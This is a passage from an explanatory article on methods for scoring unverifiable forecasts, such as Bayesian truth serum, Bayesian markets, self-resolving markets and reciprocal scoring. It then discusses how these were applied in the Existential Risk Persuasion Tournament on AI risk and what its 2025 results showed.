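Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, found that the method also improved honesty in large online surveys where they knew what distribution of answers to expect from honest people. It changed the results of a marketing survey too, but they could not tell whether it improved them because they could not know the honest answers. Experiments like these offer only indirect support for using the truth serum in forecasting, because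 a good forecast may take days of research and recognizing a name takes none.

The same two questions can also help an organiser choose an answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed picking the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share. In the Harrisburg example, the rule picks "yes", which is correct, although 60% said "no". People who know the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to think it is Philadelphia, so they don't expect "yes" to be popular. The rule can correct a mistaken majority, but only if some people know the right answer.

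Baillon's *Bayesian markets* replace the predictions with a bet. Each person answers "yes" or "no". Those who say "yes" may then buy an asset whose value is the share of "yes" answers, and those who say "no" may sell it. In the panel example, members who found a sign expect the asset to be worth 0.30 and the others expect 0.10. At a price of 0.20, both groups expect to profit by answering honestly and trading. Baillon suggests using these markets for opinions about the distant future, such as the long-term effects of climate change, though they handle only yes-or-no questions.

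### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that collects probabilities and combines them. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and each report a new one. After every report the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and the market pays everyone else according to how much they moved the forecast towards the final one. If a trader changes the forecast from *q₀* to *q*, and the final forecast is *f*, she earns

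*f* ln(*q*/*q₀*) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q₀*)).

For example, if she raises the forecast from 50% to 60% and the market closes at 70%, she earns 0.7 × ln 1.2 + 0.3 × ln 0.8 = 0.06. If it closes at 50%, she loses 0.02.

This design reduces the incentive to rely on shared information because later traders who see her forecast can infer her evidence and use it in their own forecasts, without having to find it independently.

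However, she can also mislead them. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a trader whose evidence is either weak, which should move her from 50% to 49%, or strong, which should move her to 99%. Suppose she has the weak evidence, and the next trader, who sets the final forecast, knows very little. If she honestly reports 49%, the final forecast will also be about 49%, and she will earn almost nothing. If she reports 99%, the next trader will believe her and report about 99%, and she will earn about 0.64.

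The market therefore scores her against someone much later. The traders in between bring their own evidence, which gradually outweighs her lie. The number of traders needed depends on how much each one knows. If each has a clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, the paper's formula shows that 45 later traders guarantee that the final forecast she expects is within one percentage point of her true belief. If the clues are right 60% of the time, the guarantee requires 149. Fewer traders may be enough to make honesty her best strategy if her evidence can take only a few values, because any believable lie must then be large.

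Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if there are enough traders, each with some useful evidence, and all of them are rational, are indifferent to risk and share a common prior. The traders' evidence must also be independent given the outcome, so that one trader's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This condition is hard to meet for long-range questions, where 45 traders may all have read the same few reports. The proof also leaves out the cost of research. The researchers call for experiments to test whether the market would work in practice.

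### When everyone agrees

Peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum and self-resolving markets still have *uninformative equilibria*, in which everyone gives the same answer regardless of their evidence. Waggoner and Chen proved that such equilibria are almost impossible to avoid when nobody can check the answers. Srinivasan and colleagues cite work by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) on how serious the problem can be. The methods differ in how much they reward forecasters in these equilibria.

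Under peer prediction, panel members can score better by all giving the same answer than by reporting honestly. If everyone reports finding nothing, each report is scored as a 10% forecast of an event that never happens, giving a Brier score of 0.01. Honest members would average about 0.105, which is much worse.

The truth serum gives a panel no collective reason to prefer honesty, because scores under the full formula always average zero. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero, the same as an honest panel's average.

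Self-resolving markets have uninformative equilibria, but traders expect to earn more by being honest. Traders who repeat the previous forecast earn zero because they haven't changed it. Bayesian markets have no equilibrium in which people take part and all give the same answer. If everyone gave the same answer, no trades would take place and nobody would earn anything, so people who join only for a profit would stay out. Everyone staying out is still an equilibrium, but it pays less than taking part honestly.

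Forecasters can all be honest and still be wrong as a group. Suppose the technology in the earlier example is really 10 years away. The private estimates average 10 years, but the public estimate is 20. Each honest forecaster gives the public estimate half the weight, so their average forecast is 15 years no matter how many forecasters there are. Forecasters who report in sequence and see each other's forecasts, as in a self-resolving market, can do better because each adds new evidence to the earlier forecasts. After nine forecasters, the forecast would be about 11 years.

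That improvement depends on the private estimates being right on average. If everyone relied on the same flawed study, the private estimates may also centre on 20 years. Honest forecasters will then report 20 and score well because their peers agree. None of these methods can correct the mistake, because they compare forecasts only with other people's reports.

Something similar happened in Weaver and Prelec's survey with the invented term "interjunction", which resembles the grammatical term "interjection". Among students whose pay depended on the truth serum, 54% said they recognized it, about the same as in the control group. The researchers think many of them sincerely believed it was a real word.

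## What have these scores shown about long-range AI questions?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger and Tetlock run with Josh Rosenberg, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament applied reciprocal scoring to questions about AI and other threats as far ahead as 2100. The forecasters who best predicted other people's answers thought AI was less dangerous than the rest did. This could mean that better judges are less worried, but there is a simpler explanation, and later results have not favored either side.

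### How the tournament used reciprocal scoring

The tournament began with 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, reverses these two numbers but also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which is more than the 80 that the reversed numbers allow.

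Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and in the fourth each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Karger explained the payments in Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. For short-range questions, the organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a proper score. For long-range questions about existential risk, each forecaster gave her own probability and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would each say. Only the two predictions could earn her money. Forecasters could also win cash prizes for the comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

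Unlike the COVID-19 tournament, this tournament kept people's own long-range forecasts separate from the predictions it rewarded. The published risk estimates are mostly these unpaid forecasts, so reciprocal scoring could only have affected them indirectly, for example by making people think harder about why others disagreed.

### The forecasts

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median probabilities that AI will cause each by 2100, along with the medians for the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

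| Group | People | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 30 (29 for extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| Top-scoring AI experts | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

After months of argument, the AI experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Karger said the experts' median had started at 6% and the superforecasters' at 0.5%. The gap in percentage points halved, but he was unsure how much of that was due to persuasion, because news about AI safety may also have reassured the experts.

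The top-scoring superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI was less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters, while their estimate of catastrophe risk was only 15% below the median. Among the AI experts the differences were larger, about twelvefold for extinction and fourfold for catastrophe, but the top-scoring group had just five people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not just AI.

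### Better judgment, or an easier guess?

One explanation is that people who understand others' reasoning also understand the world better. Hadshar considers it plausible that forecasters with better reciprocal scores are generally more accurate, in which case the lower estimates would deserve more weight. Some evidence supports this link for short-range questions, including studies of proxy scores in the Good Judgment Project, but nobody can yet check it for forecasts about 2100.

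Familiarity could also explain part of the pattern. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts only because they predicted other superforecasters better. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. This could explain why they outscored the experts, but it doesn't obviously explain why the people with better scores within each group were less worried.

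A third explanation, which doesn't assume that anyone has better judgment, is that people tend to use their own opinion as a guide to other people's. Someone whose opinion is close to the median will therefore find the median easier to guess. Extinction forecasts are also lopsided, because a forecast can be far above a median of 3% but at most three percentage points below it.

The scale used for guessing and scoring can make the forecasters who best guess the group's median look less worried than the group. Suppose five forecasters put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, so the median is 3%. Each guesses that the median lies halfway between her own answer and 3%, and their guesses miss by 1.45, 1, 0, 3.5 and 13.5 percentage points. The three best guessers are those who said 0.1%, 1% and 3%, and their median is 1%, although the example doesn't show who is right. If the forecasters thought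 in ratios and the organisers scored them in ratios, the three best would be those who said 1%, 3% and 10%, and their median would be 3%.

The tournament's results roughly fit this explanation. The top-scoring superforecasters' 0.088% is less than a quarter of 0.38%, but only about 0.3 percentage points below it. An expert who said 20% would have been much further from both groups' medians.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Those overestimates would have lowered their reciprocal scores whether or not their own view of the risk was correct. The paper suggests that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will prove them wrong soon, which would explain why the same group made especially extreme forecasts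 about the distant future but not the near future. But a reasonable person may also treat her own opinion as evidence of what others think, as the Bayesian truth serum assumes, and she would make the same kind of error if her opinion was unusual.

Researchers could separate skill from closeness to the median by comparing people whose own forecasts were equally far from the median. If those who better predicted others' forecasts also did better on questions that have resolved, reciprocal scores would measure more than how typical a person's opinions are. Until someone shows that, the link between good reciprocal scores and low risk estimates is weak evidence that the risk is low.

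### Criticisms of the method

Reciprocal scoring works only if forecasters expect each other to make an effort, and effort in the tournament was uneven. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, leaving 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. Karger read many of the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent and others childish. He doubted that the dropouts had changed the final medians much, because the people who stayed rarely changed their minds.

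Several participants described their experience in comments on the institute's announcement. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the details had faded from memory. This participant also struggled through notes that others seemed to have written in a hurry, felt that the team was like a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and suggested groups of three to five. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated disagreements and had wanted to set up calls.

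The Unjournal (2024), which publishes evaluations of research, commissioned two reviews of the tournament's report. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified AI-written comparison of the reviews with the later journal article, lists their criticisms, including a lack of training for forecasters, confidence intervals that don't properly reflect uncertainty, and the possibility that seeing earlier forecasts anchored people's answers. Anchoring would be a particular problem for a score based on agreement, because people who start from the same number are likely to end up near each other.

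The format of a question can have a similar effect. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected superforecasters and experts to be less sensitive to the format, though the survey didn't test them. Reciprocal scores would not reveal this distortion if all the forecasters shared it.

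### What happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published in September 2025, compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems achieved.

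| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four tests are not independent, since faster progress in language models would raise all four results. The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from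 the superforecasters. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group did not beat a simple rule that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports using a panel's median as a reference forecast rather than any one member's opinion. However, the median did not beat the trend rule either.

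The institute also checked whether accurate short-range forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. For every risk it examined, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the idea that people with good reciprocal scores gave low risk estimates because they were better forecasters, since the most accurate short-range forecasters should then have been less worried too. The evidence is limited because 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill, and skill at short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones.

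Another reason for the missing correlation is that the two sides expected much the same things in the near future. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found little difference in their short-range forecasts, so the outcomes can't show which side is right about 2100.

A later project by the institute brought together 22 people chosen for their opposing views on AI. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Even the best question was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

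### Should superforecasters be the reference?

The 2025 results weaken the case for using superforecasters alone as the reference on AI questions. Suppose an organiser had treated the MMLU result as a yes-or-no question and scored everyone against the superforecasters' 7.2%. Someone who agreed with the experts and said 25% would have received a penalty of 0.032, and someone who said 7.2% would have received none. Once the result was known, the first forecaster would have had the better Brier score, 0.56 compared with 0.86, so the intersubjective score would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

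The superforecasters could still be right about extinction, because their low estimates depend on more than how quickly they expect AI to improve. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labor or had transformed the world to a similar degree. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with an earlier 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. The experts' median was 6%, up from 2%. Even when they assumed the same advance in AI, the two groups disagreed about what would happen next, including whether governments would regulate AI effectively and whether people would give dangerous systems control.

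The results also don't show that AI experts should be the reference instead. The experts had volunteered for a months-long project, and about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement. Selection may also have affected which superforecasters took part. Three told Karger they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

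The tournament asked people to predict each group's forecast separately, so it didn't have to choose one as the reference. A single reference of 0.38% or 3% would have hidden the disagreement between the groups. Karger advises people who use the forecasts to try both numbers. If both lead to the same decision, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. Otherwise, they should be less confident about what to do.

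### Do peer-scored forecasts last longer?

Karger and colleagues had predicted that intersubjective forecasts would remain more reliable than ordinary ones over long horizons, partly because quick feedback makes people more careful. The worried participants' extreme long-range forecasts fit the idea that people are less careful when feedback is slow. But the same people were also wrong when they predicted others' forecasts, even though those were the predictions that could earn them money.

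The 2025 check compared superforecasters with experts, so it did not test the prediction. That would require comparing forecasts made under the two kinds of scoring. The tournament's design makes this difficult, because organisers used outcome scores for questions up to 2030 and reciprocal scores for later ones. If the later forecasts are less accurate, the longer horizon and the different scoring could each be responsible. In a fair test, organisers would randomly assign people to one kind of scoring, ask both groups the same questions at several horizons, and compare their accuracy once the outcomes are known.

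The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The institute plans to compare people's accuracy on questions resolving in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which will show whether those who forecast well over short periods also do so over longer ones. The results will matter for choosing a reference panel, but they can't establish which kind of scoring works better.

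### Scoring AI forecasters against a crowd

Researchers have also used human forecasts as a temporary standard for AI systems. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the forecasts of AI systems and people, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Under its original 2024 design, it scored AI systems' answers to unresolved questions from these sources against the crowd's forecast. This gave quick results on questions that might stay open for years, but a system could do well by imitating the crowd, and a system with a more accurate forecast would score worse than the imitator until the question resolved. If the crowd in 2022 had been as doubtful as the superforecasters were about an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, a system that correctly expected the gold medal would have scored poorly on that question for three years.
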